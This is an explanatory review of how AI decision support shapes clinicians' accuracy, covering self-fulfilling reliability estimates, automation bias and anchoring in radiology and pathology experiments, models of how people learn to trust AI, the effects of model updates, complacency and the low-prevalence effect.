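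Perdomo observes that predictions can be calibrated even within every subgroup of cases, a standard known as multicalibration, and still shape the outcomes. Someone looking at the data could then conclude that the predictor is very good and has no influence. In his example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast is right. Yet a forecaster that picks at random between 50% and a slightly higher number can come arbitrarily close to passing every calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast.

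*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the same difficulty in a case with higher stakes. White American trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers did break strikes, because few other jobs were open to them, and the unionists took this as proof. Observing the excluded workers could never have corrected the belief. The evidence against it came from industries where unions began to admit Black workers, whose strikebreaking then virtually disappeared.

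Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turns this into a general test by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the expectation may have caused the success or may just have reflected the pupil's talent. Biggs stresses that expectations commonly just reflect talent, which is why people so easily assume they do even when the expectation caused the success. Applying the test to a reliability estimate means changing the estimate for some people or cases and checking whether their accuracy follows.

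### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) develops a medical version of the argument, in which the prediction is about a patient. In its example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who benefited most from it, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

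A model's measured performance can improve after deployment even when its use leads to more deaths. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treated everyone, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survived six months. It now uses a model to choose whom to treat, and treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. The second group goes untreated, and only 30 of them survive. Deaths rise from 80 to 100. The AUC, the standard measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the chance that the model scores a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so anyone monitoring the model by its AUC would conclude that deployment had gone well.

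Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this must happen under certain conditions. Suppose a hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment helps every group, and the hospital now reserves it for patients with a good prognosis. Then the change does harm and the AUC cannot fall, however well or badly the model predicted on old data. In their simulations, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The work contains no patient data, and the theorem covers only a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. It therefore doesn't show how often such harm occurs in practice.

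Their definition of "self-fulfilling" also differs from the one above, because it requires only that the AUC not fall after deployment. A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, since the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients now survive. Once retrained, the model predicts 30% and passes the check. The hospital goes on withholding treatment, so the prediction is both calibrated and self-fulfilling.

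This makes records from before deployment valuable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment either left treatments unchanged or changed them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Similarly, a radiologist with an accuracy of 0.6 both before and after deployment has not become less accurate overall. But her earlier record provides little evidence about whether she would have reached 0.9 if the system had left more cases to her. Finding that out requires running the system with the higher estimate.

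Acting on a prediction of a bad outcome can also prevent that outcome and so make the prediction wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a hospital that prevents readmissions by following up patients with a high predicted risk. If a low reliability estimate leads a hospital to retrain a radiologist and she improves, the estimate is self-defeating but beneficial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that preventing bad outcomes in this way can lower a model's AUC, and a hospital might then withdraw a useful model.

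### Merton, the economists and the Lucas critique

Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His main illustration was a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He mentioned the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. The proofs that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon published six years later rest on the continuity argument given above for A(q). Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the proofs are demanding because the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies a correct forecast may not exist, unless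 the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), other critics objected that people's reactions are rarely continuous. This objection applies with some force to deferral rules with a cutoff.

The economist John Muth built on these proofs in his 1961 work on rational expectations, and Robert Lucas drew on Muth's work. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that the parameters of economic models summarize how people decide, and that people decide differently once policy changes. A model that forecasts well under the present policy therefore provides no evidence about what a new policy would do. Lucas added that parameters also drift because technology changes, not only because people adapt. A radiologist's measured accuracy is a parameter of this kind. If a developer takes it from a hospital without AI and uses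 it to design a system that decides most scans by itself, the developer is assuming that the radiologist will work the same way under a very different policy.

### Two hard cases

The radiologist in the self-fulfilling example has an accuracy of 0.78, but a lucky pilot measures it as 0.80. The system therefore assigns her the scans, and with practice she reaches 0.90 and finds cancers that the AI would have missed. The resulting estimate of 0.90 is self-fulfilling because a slightly lower pilot result would have left her at 0.6. The term describes where her accuracy came from, and the accuracy can still be real and welcome.

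Merton required the original belief to be false. Biggs requires only that it be "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality, and this wording covers her case. He also requires that someone involved mistake the effect of the belief for a fact that was there all along, a condition the response function lacks. A supervisor who gives a junior colleague hard cases to develop her skill doesn't make this mistake. But a developer who reads 0.90 as talent that the pilot uncovered is making it, and will probably conclude that the colleagues rated 0.6 have less talent.

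The label can also stop applying. Suppose the developer then lowers her estimate to 0.70, and a year later she still reads with an accuracy of 0.90. Her response function has become flat, so her accuracy no longer depends on the estimate, whatever first produced it. If her accuracy instead came from the effort she made while the system trusted her, it will drop again. A(q) therefore depends on a person's history, and may need measuring again after a long period under one estimate.

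To show that trust caused an improvement, an experiment has to set the initial level of trust arbitrarily. Biggs describes the classic design, which Rosenthal and Jacobson used in 1968. They chose some pupils at random, convinced the teachers that these pupils had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year. Because the selection was random, a difference in results measures the effect of the teachers' expectations. Biggs regards such experiments as giving a lower bound on that effect, since people often see through a planted belief. An AI system would act on a planted estimate without suspicion, so this weakness would matter less, though the radiologist might still notice that her caseload had changed.

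The other hard case is an estimate that becomes accurate only because the system acted on it. Suppose the answer key for the pilot contains errors, so that the same radiologist, whose accuracy is 0.78, scores 0.60. The system stops sending her the scans, she loses practice, and a year later her accuracy is 0.60. Palacio-Vera notes that self-fulfilling expectations can confirm a false prediction in this way. If the developer then corrects the key and tests her again, she still scores 0.60, and the mistake seems to have been harmless. But rescoring her original pilot with the corrected key would give about 0.78. If the system acted on that figure, it would send her the scans again, and she would rise to 0.90, provided her response function still holds.

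An estimate can also be right by coincidence. If new scanners raise a radiologist's accuracy by five percentage points while reliance on the AI lowers it by five, an estimate of 0.90 from before deployment is still correct. By the definitions, it isn't stale, because it matches her present accuracy, and it isn't self-fulfilling if her accuracy would have been 0.90 whatever the estimate was. But it stays correct only while the two effects cancel out. If the hospital moves her to a site that has the AI but still uses the old scanners, her accuracy will be 0.85 and the estimate will be wrong.

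## Automation bias and anchoring: how shown advice changes a judgement

An AI system changes a person's accuracy most quickly by showing them its answer. The suggestion affects their next judgement, whereas skill takes months to fade. Developers often estimate people's reliability from judgements they made without suggestions, so the estimate can be wrong from the first day of use.

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, for example recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked a harmless shadow on her mammogram. An error of omission is missing something the automation did not flag, such as a tumour the AI left unmarked. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of the error or regard the system as better than themselves.

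Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number draws people's estimates towards it. Some researchers treat anchoring on AI output as part of automation bias, but automation bias is always a mistake, whereas anchoring can also bring someone closer to the truth. A pathologist who would have estimated 30%, but writes 40% after seeing the AI's 50%, has moved halfway to the anchor, which makes the estimate more accurate only if the right answer is above 35%.

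Experiments therefore measure the two differently. To detect errors of commission, researchers count the cases in which a person was right alone and wrong after seeing wrong advice. To detect errors of omission, they compare how many unflagged targets people find with and without the AI. For anchoring, they measure how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

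The pathologist's weight is 10/20, or 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it completely has a weight of 1.

Another approach varies when the advice appears. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment where six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the wrong rating appeared before the radiologist's own reading, radiologists followed it in 36.1% of cases. When it appeared afterwards, they gave up a correct reading for it in 33.9%. The researchers called the first effect automation bias and the second anchoring. The second label is odd, because the radiologist's own reading came first, and anchoring in the usual sense would make her keep it. Both effects look like errors of commission, and they were about equally common.

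### Pathologists and the 25% line

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a real AI system's prediction shown. The predictions were accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest. In each round, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown on half of the images.

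Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample in which at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert followed the AI's prediction from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one, so these changes more often did harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

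The 7% is hard to interpret. The 560 estimates include images where the AI was on the correct side and this error was impossible, so the rate on the remaining images must be higher. But experts who judge the same image twice don't always agree with themselves, and nobody in the study repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that explained each final estimate by the expert's own earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's prediction, with a weight of 0.44. They call this moderate anchoring, but note that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, so a weight of 0.44 is not in itself a bias. The experts also moved their estimates towards poor predictions, though less strongly than towards good ones, which is better evidence of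 bias.

Time pressure increased the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48, but there were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown. The reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 estimates in each group, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about six and could be due to chance.

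The experts felt more confident with the AI's help, and those who felt most confident in the assisted round had tended to follow the AI more. This matters for systems that route cases by a person's stated confidence, because the advice itself can raise that confidence.

### What people do with a deferred case

Most research on learning to defer assumed that people judge a deferred case just as they would have judged it on their own. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) appear to be the first to have tested this assumption directly, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*.

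Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI model had sorted most of the photographs and deferred to humans on about 1%, those with scores at which volunteers had been more accurate than the model in the past. The researchers showed each person 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each of four messages. The model was right on exactly half of the 80.

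| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.6% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The averages that Bondi and colleagues report imply the two approximate figures.)

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the deferral as a sign of a hard photograph and concentrated more, but they did not time the responses, so this is unconfirmed. Showing people the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, from about 66% to 71%, when the prediction was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong, from 50.6% to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

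Wrong predictions seem to have changed more answers than right ones because more people would have disagreed with them. A prediction can change an answer only if the person would otherwise have disagreed with it. Where the model was right, 34% of answers would have been wrong without the prediction, and showing it corrected 5.1 percentage points, or about one in seven of those answers. Where the model was wrong, 51% of answers would have been correct without the prediction, and showing it made 8.7 points wrong, or about one in six, so people were about equally easy to persuade in both cases.

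The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let a be a person's unaided accuracy on some kind of case, m the model's accuracy on the same cases, and s the person's reliance, meaning how often the person switches to the model's answer when the two differ. If s is the same whether the model is right or wrong, then

aided accuracy = a + s(m − a).

Switching to the model's answer corrects the cases that only the model had right and introduces errors in those that only the person had right. The difference between these two shares is m − a, so following advice indiscriminately moves a person's accuracy towards the model's. For example, the invented radiologist who settled disagreements by tossing a coin (s = 0.5) saw her accuracy fall from a = 0.84 to 0.83, because the model's accuracy was m = 0.82.

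The deferral rule hands over the cases on which the person is more accurate than the model, so m − a is negative on those cases. Showing the person the model's answer there lowers accuracy unless the person can tell good advice from bad. This can undo part of the benefit of deferral.

The average loss may be small. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred on, as opposed to those in the balanced sample. At that rate, the gains and losses above would leave a net loss of about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. But the person would still be less likely to correct the model when it was wrong, which is when a second judgement is most useful.

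### Help on hard questions, and good advice ignored

The rule predicts that advice will help when the model is more accurate than the person, as GPT-5-mini was on the hard questions that Xu and colleagues used. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by about ten points, but the gain was clear only on questions where the model was right.

Xu and colleagues regard this asymmetry as evidence of overreliance. More directly, they found that people adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong, which is only slightly better than adopting suggestions indiscriminately. People also favoured the first of the two suggestions even when the second was correct, which is anchoring in its original sense.

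Still, the advice did no measurable harm. Where the model was wrong, people alone had been right on only 19.3% of answers, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could change to wrong ones. In the camera-trap experiment, people alone had been right on 50.6% of such answers. The asymmetry is also uncertain, since the gain was 12 points larger where the model was right than where it was wrong, with a standard error of about seven points.

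The study provides weaker evidence on whether combining people and AI is worthwhile. Combining answers by confidence gave a 0.4-point gain, but Xu and colleagues estimate that they had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result doesn't establish a gain or rule out a modest one.

People can err by ignoring good advice as well as by following bad advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls the first error disuse of automation and the second misuse, terms from a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Disuse can come from algorithm aversion, in which people reject an accurate system, often after seeing it make a mistake, or from overconfidence in their own ability.

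The experiments that found overreliance also found that underreliance was common. Even with the model's help, Xu and colleagues' participants answered wrongly 39% of the time on questions the model got right. Some overrode correct suggestions about long texts. The pathologists were reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted them, whether or not these were correct. In earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards the advice they were given.

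Such caution can reduce accuracy. If a person is right on 80% of some kind of case and the model on 95%, a reliance of 0.3 gives an aided accuracy of 84.5%, more than ten points below the model alone. Raising reliance would help here but would lower accuracy on cases where the person does better than the model. A general warning not to trust the AI therefore trades over-reliance for under-reliance unless it also helps people recognize which advice is wrong. A survey of trust also doesn't establish how people will behave. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action that also depends on things like time and workload.

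### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

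Part of the gap probably comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, rather than from wrong ones misleading them. The experiment can't show how large that part is because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the experiment didn't use a real AI product.

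*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison between reading alone and reading with AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. This time the AI's mistakes were genuine. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, so their rate of omission errors roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%.

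More surprisingly, the readers raised fewer false alarms when they could see the AI's. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the AI displayed three prompts. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The prompts had scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

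If readers were generally more reluctant to recall patients in the second round, hits and false alarms would both fall, which would explain both results. The unaided round always came first, so the order of the rounds may also have contributed. Eye tracking provides some evidence that readers searched less with the AI. On the missed cancers, they fixated 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 without, a small difference compared with a 32-point loss of sensitivity.

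Other experiments have found that false alarms do mislead people, mainly beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 7 times in 30, down from 19 in 30, while very experienced readers stayed at 19 in 30. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on cancers but left advanced residents' accuracy unchanged.

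Experience may protect better against a false mark than against a missing one, because an expert can examine a marked spot and dismiss it but has no prompt to look again at an unmarked tumour. This would fit the aneurysm results and those of Taib and colleagues, but not every study supports it. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment did much worse with wrong suggestions, and the most experienced pair in the AuntMinnieEurope account still followed 30% of the wrong ratings they saw first.

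### How far the experiments generalize

One objection to this evidence is that the experiments are short and artificial. The participants in the camera-trap and complementarity studies were lay people with little stake in the answers. The effect also appeared in professionals, but those studies tested only 28 pathologists and ten mammogram readers, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. When Bondi and colleagues gave their test to two experts on the Serengeti photographs, being told of a deferral helped both, but the rest of the pattern differed from that of the lay participants. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific results to hold across datasets or levels of expertise.

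The error rates are unrealistic too. The AI was wrong on 28 of Taib and colleagues' 60 cases, a far higher rate than in ordinary screening. Rarer errors do less total harm, but they also give people fewer chances to learn that the system fails, so each wrong suggestion could sway them more in practice. These experiments can't show whether it does, and they are too short to show whether the effect fades with experience or turns into complacency.

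The effect depends on the task. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how people reading X-rays changed their answers after AI feedback. The table shows its results alongside those of the two experiments with lay people. The last column gives the AI accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel out if the changes in people's answers stayed the same.

| Task and participants | Change where AI is right | Change where AI is wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
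|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap photographs, lay people | +5.1 points | −8.7 points | 63% |
| Hard questions, lay people | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) | none |
| X-rays, all participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points | 26% |
| X-rays, students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points | 42% |

Most medical AI performs well above these break-even points on ordinary cases, which helps explain why many studies find that AI improves reading overall. The radiological society RSNA describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent longer looking at real lesions. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a prospective study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of specialists.

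That study appeared in the same journal a week after the one by Taib and colleagues. The two studies' findings are compatible, although Pesapane presents them as opposites in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and concludes that hospitals should evaluate the clinician and the model as a pair. If the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and its marks raise readers' sensitivity on those 90 from 75% to 85%, readers find nine more. If their sensitivity on the other ten falls from 71% to 39%, they find about three fewer. The programme then detects about six more cancers overall, even though its readers have become much worse at catching those the AI misses.

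The interface also affects how people use advice. In the radiologists' experiment with shifted ratings, adding a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI cut both kinds of error roughly in half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the heatmaps came in the last of three phases, so the readers may have learned to distrust the system by then. Bengio and colleagues describe an annotation experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. They add that automation bias also seems to vary with accountability.

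### What unaided records leave out

Because of this variation, a developer cannot estimate people's reliability with advice by measuring them alone and subtracting a fixed amount. The correction depends on the task, the person, the display and how often the AI is right, and even its sign can change. In the camera-trap experiment, the same people judging comparable photographs scored from about 57% to 62% depending on the message. A gap of that size can reverse a deferral decision when the person and the model are close in accuracy.

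The larger error concerns the cases the AI gets wrong. A hospital with records of its readers working alone might calculate that they catch 71% of the cancers the AI misses, and rely on them to keep catching that share. If they behave like Taib and colleagues' readers, they will catch 39% once the AI's marks are on the screen. Overall aided accuracy wouldn't reveal this drop either, since it mostly reflects cases the AI gets right. A developer needs to know how accurate people are with the actual display in view, separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong.

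Hiding the AI's answer, as CoDoC does, removes much of the problem but doesn't fully restore the conditions under which the records were made. People may still know that the AI deferred, which was enough to change accuracy in the camera-trap experiment. The mix of cases also changes. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts scans by risk, a radiologist's reading list can contain a higher proportion of cancers than the ordinary lists on which benchmarks are based. This may shift her willingness to flag a scan without her noticing, even if she never sees an AI suggestion.

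## How reliance, attention and skill change with long use

After two years of working with an AI system, a radiologist may catch fewer of its mistakes than she did at first. Three gradual changes could cause this, and they look much the same in everyday records. She may follow the AI's output more often, which is a change in reliance. She may search each scan less thoroughly because the AI is searching too, which is a change in attention. Or she may have become worse at recognizing a tumour even when she looks directly at it, which is a loss of skill. Skill can also grow if the AI keeps pointing out things she used to overlook.

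A hospital can tell changes in reliance, attention and skill apart by varying her working conditions. The table gives the expected result if only one of the three has changed.

| Change | With the AI's output | AI hidden, ordinary work | AI hidden, announced test with ample time | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliance | Follows wrong advice more often | Accuracy as before | Accuracy as before | Seeing the AI fail |
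| Less attention | Searches less, misses more unflagged tumours | Accuracy may stay low for a while | Accuracy recovers | Fewer competing tasks, more frequent targets |
| Lost skill | Corrects fewer of the AI's errors | Accuracy lower | Accuracy still lower | Practice |

A hypothetical radiologist's unaided accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.78 over two years. The AI was offline during the second measurement, so she wasn't copying wrong advice. But she was doing ordinary work, so the fall could come from inattention as well as lost skill. An announced test to help distinguish these causes has to use the same mix of cases as a test from before deployment, because a different share of cancers could change her willingness to raise an alarm.

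### How people learn to trust an AI

People revise their trust in an AI as they see it succeed and fail. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, explain this with a rule from reinforcement learning, in which people adjust an expectation in proportion to how far the outcome differed from it. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

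In the model, a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that it is right:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is baseline trust, and w is the person's sensitivity to stated confidence. After each answer the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference δ = g − v then changes both quantities:

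- b rises by α_b × δ
- w rises by α_w × δ × log(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w differ between people, and also depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

On average, participants started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they took a stated confidence of 90% to mean an 89% chance of being right, and 50% to mean 65%. For people who worked with an overconfident AI, the average learning rates after an error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. At these rates, one wrong answer at 90% confidence lowers the perceived chance at that confidence from 89% to 82%. It also reduces trust in the AI's less confident answers, lowering the perceived chance at 50% confidence from 65% to 55%. One right answer at 90% confidence raises the perceived chance at that confidence only from 89% to 92%.

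Participants learned quickly. With the overconfident AI, their judgements were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. Results were similar when the AI was underconfident or had no systematic bias. In a fourth group, whose AI was more confident when it was wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%. Late in the session, 44% of that group still had accuracy at or below 60%, compared with under 15% of each other group. On average, these low-scoring participants had stopped treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, but had not learned that the AI was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

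The session lasted about nine minutes, with immediate feedback, and participants could not check the AI's answers themselves. A radiologist may wait months to learn that the AI missed a cancer, or never find out. Under the same rule, an error she doesn't notice counts as a success. If the AI is right on 90% of cases and she notices only half of its errors, experience alone would eventually bring her trust to about 95%, which is too high (assuming equal learning rates for successes and failures).

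*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) instead describes trust as a hidden state that can switch between a few levels after each outcome. Li, Lu and Yin fitted the model to the decisions of 245 people who predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 tasks. A version with three levels of trust fitted best, and it was better at predicting whether people would accept the AI's advice than a model in which people weigh costs and benefits. Trust was also more stable when the stakes were higher. The two accounts differ on whether trust changes smoothly, but under both, a measurement of reliance taken early may be wrong later.

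A radiologist can come to rely much more on an AI with little change in her overall accuracy. On the 1,000 scans described in the first section, the AI makes 180 errors, and the radiologist would have read 110 of those scans correctly by herself. If she follows the AI in 30% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, her aided accuracy is 83.4%. If this rises to 70%, her accuracy only falls to 82.6%, but the number of AI errors she corrects falls from 77 to 33.

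### Model updates and user expectations

Someone who works with an AI for long enough also learns where it fails, and so which answers to trust and which to check. A new version of the model can make this knowledge wrong, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). A short version of their work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. The developer then installs a new model that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients.

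A hypothetical example shows how the better model can do more harm. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old model made 100 errors, all on younger patients, and she caught 90 of them because she knew to check, so 10 reached patients. The new model makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients, whose results she no longer checks, so all 20 reach patients. That is twice as many as before, although the AI makes a fifth as many errors.

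Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes experiments on a platform called CAJA in which the AI was updated after 75 rounds of use. When the update conflicted with what users had learned, the human and AI together performed worse. Bansal and colleagues propose training new models with an extra penalty for incompatibility with users' expectations. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, though Microsoft reports that developers can sometimes make an update more compatible without a significant loss.

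A drop of this kind is fairly easy to recognize because it begins on the day of the update, affects the kinds of case on which the model has changed, and does not change unaided accuracy. It makes an estimate of aided accuracy out of date even though the person's skill and habits have not changed. A developer who retrains the AI every month may never have a current estimate, because users need time to discover each new pattern of errors.

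### Complacency under constant reliability

Complacency, in research on automation, means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested 24 adults on a flight simulation. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block, and participants had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed. For one group, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9, while for the other the number alternated between 14 and 9.

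In the first block the two groups did not differ significantly, but from the second block on, the group with variable reliability caught more of the software's misses. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 14 malfunctions or 9. Because the software's performance never changed, people became complacent even when it missed nearly half of the malfunctions.

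The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group, although both had done similarly well by hand during practice. The habit of not looking probably persisted for a while after the software stopped, since 100 minutes of automation is unlikely to have destroyed anyone's ability to read a gauge. A hospital that turns off its AI for an afternoon to test its radiologists' skill could mistake the same habit for a loss of skill.

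*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the published version of this research, covers two experiments with 40 people. It reports that detection under constant reliability became substantially worse after about 20 minutes. When people only had to monitor the gauges, detection was very efficient and reliability made no difference. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on how people divided their attention between tasks. A reviewer who also answers the phone and writes reports is more at risk of complacency than one who only reviews.

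Reliability does seem to matter at higher levels. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures, including a single failure of the automation across three sessions. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was poorer when the monitoring task was more demanding. The earlier experiments may have found no effect of reliability level because they compared 56% with 87.5%, both far below what Bailey and Scerbo regard as realistic.

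Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs in novices and experts alike and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. In an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues established this low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that later experiments found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer (reviewed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence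 visual search performance*).

Players of a mobile game inspected luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice recognizing the rarest items, so part of this gap may be a difference in skill.

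Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One possible explanation is that their threshold for raising an alarm shifts, as with the slow-to-alarm reader in the first section. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pool experiments on such shifts in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked. People then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which fits a shift in threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention instead, based on 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials.

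Fleck and Mitroff (2007) raised a more basic objection to the early results. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "nothing there" quickly, and in many of the laboratory misses they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff found that such misses are easy to prevent. These slips probably explain some of the four-fold increase, which may therefore overstate the effect for a radiologist who can reopen a scan. They explain less of the later findings in professionals. None of these explanations involves lost skill, so if they are right, performance should recover if targets become common again.

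### Why a better AI can lower a reviewer's detection rate

When an AI improves, its errors become rarer and the person reviewing its output has more reason to trust it. Both changes can lower the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

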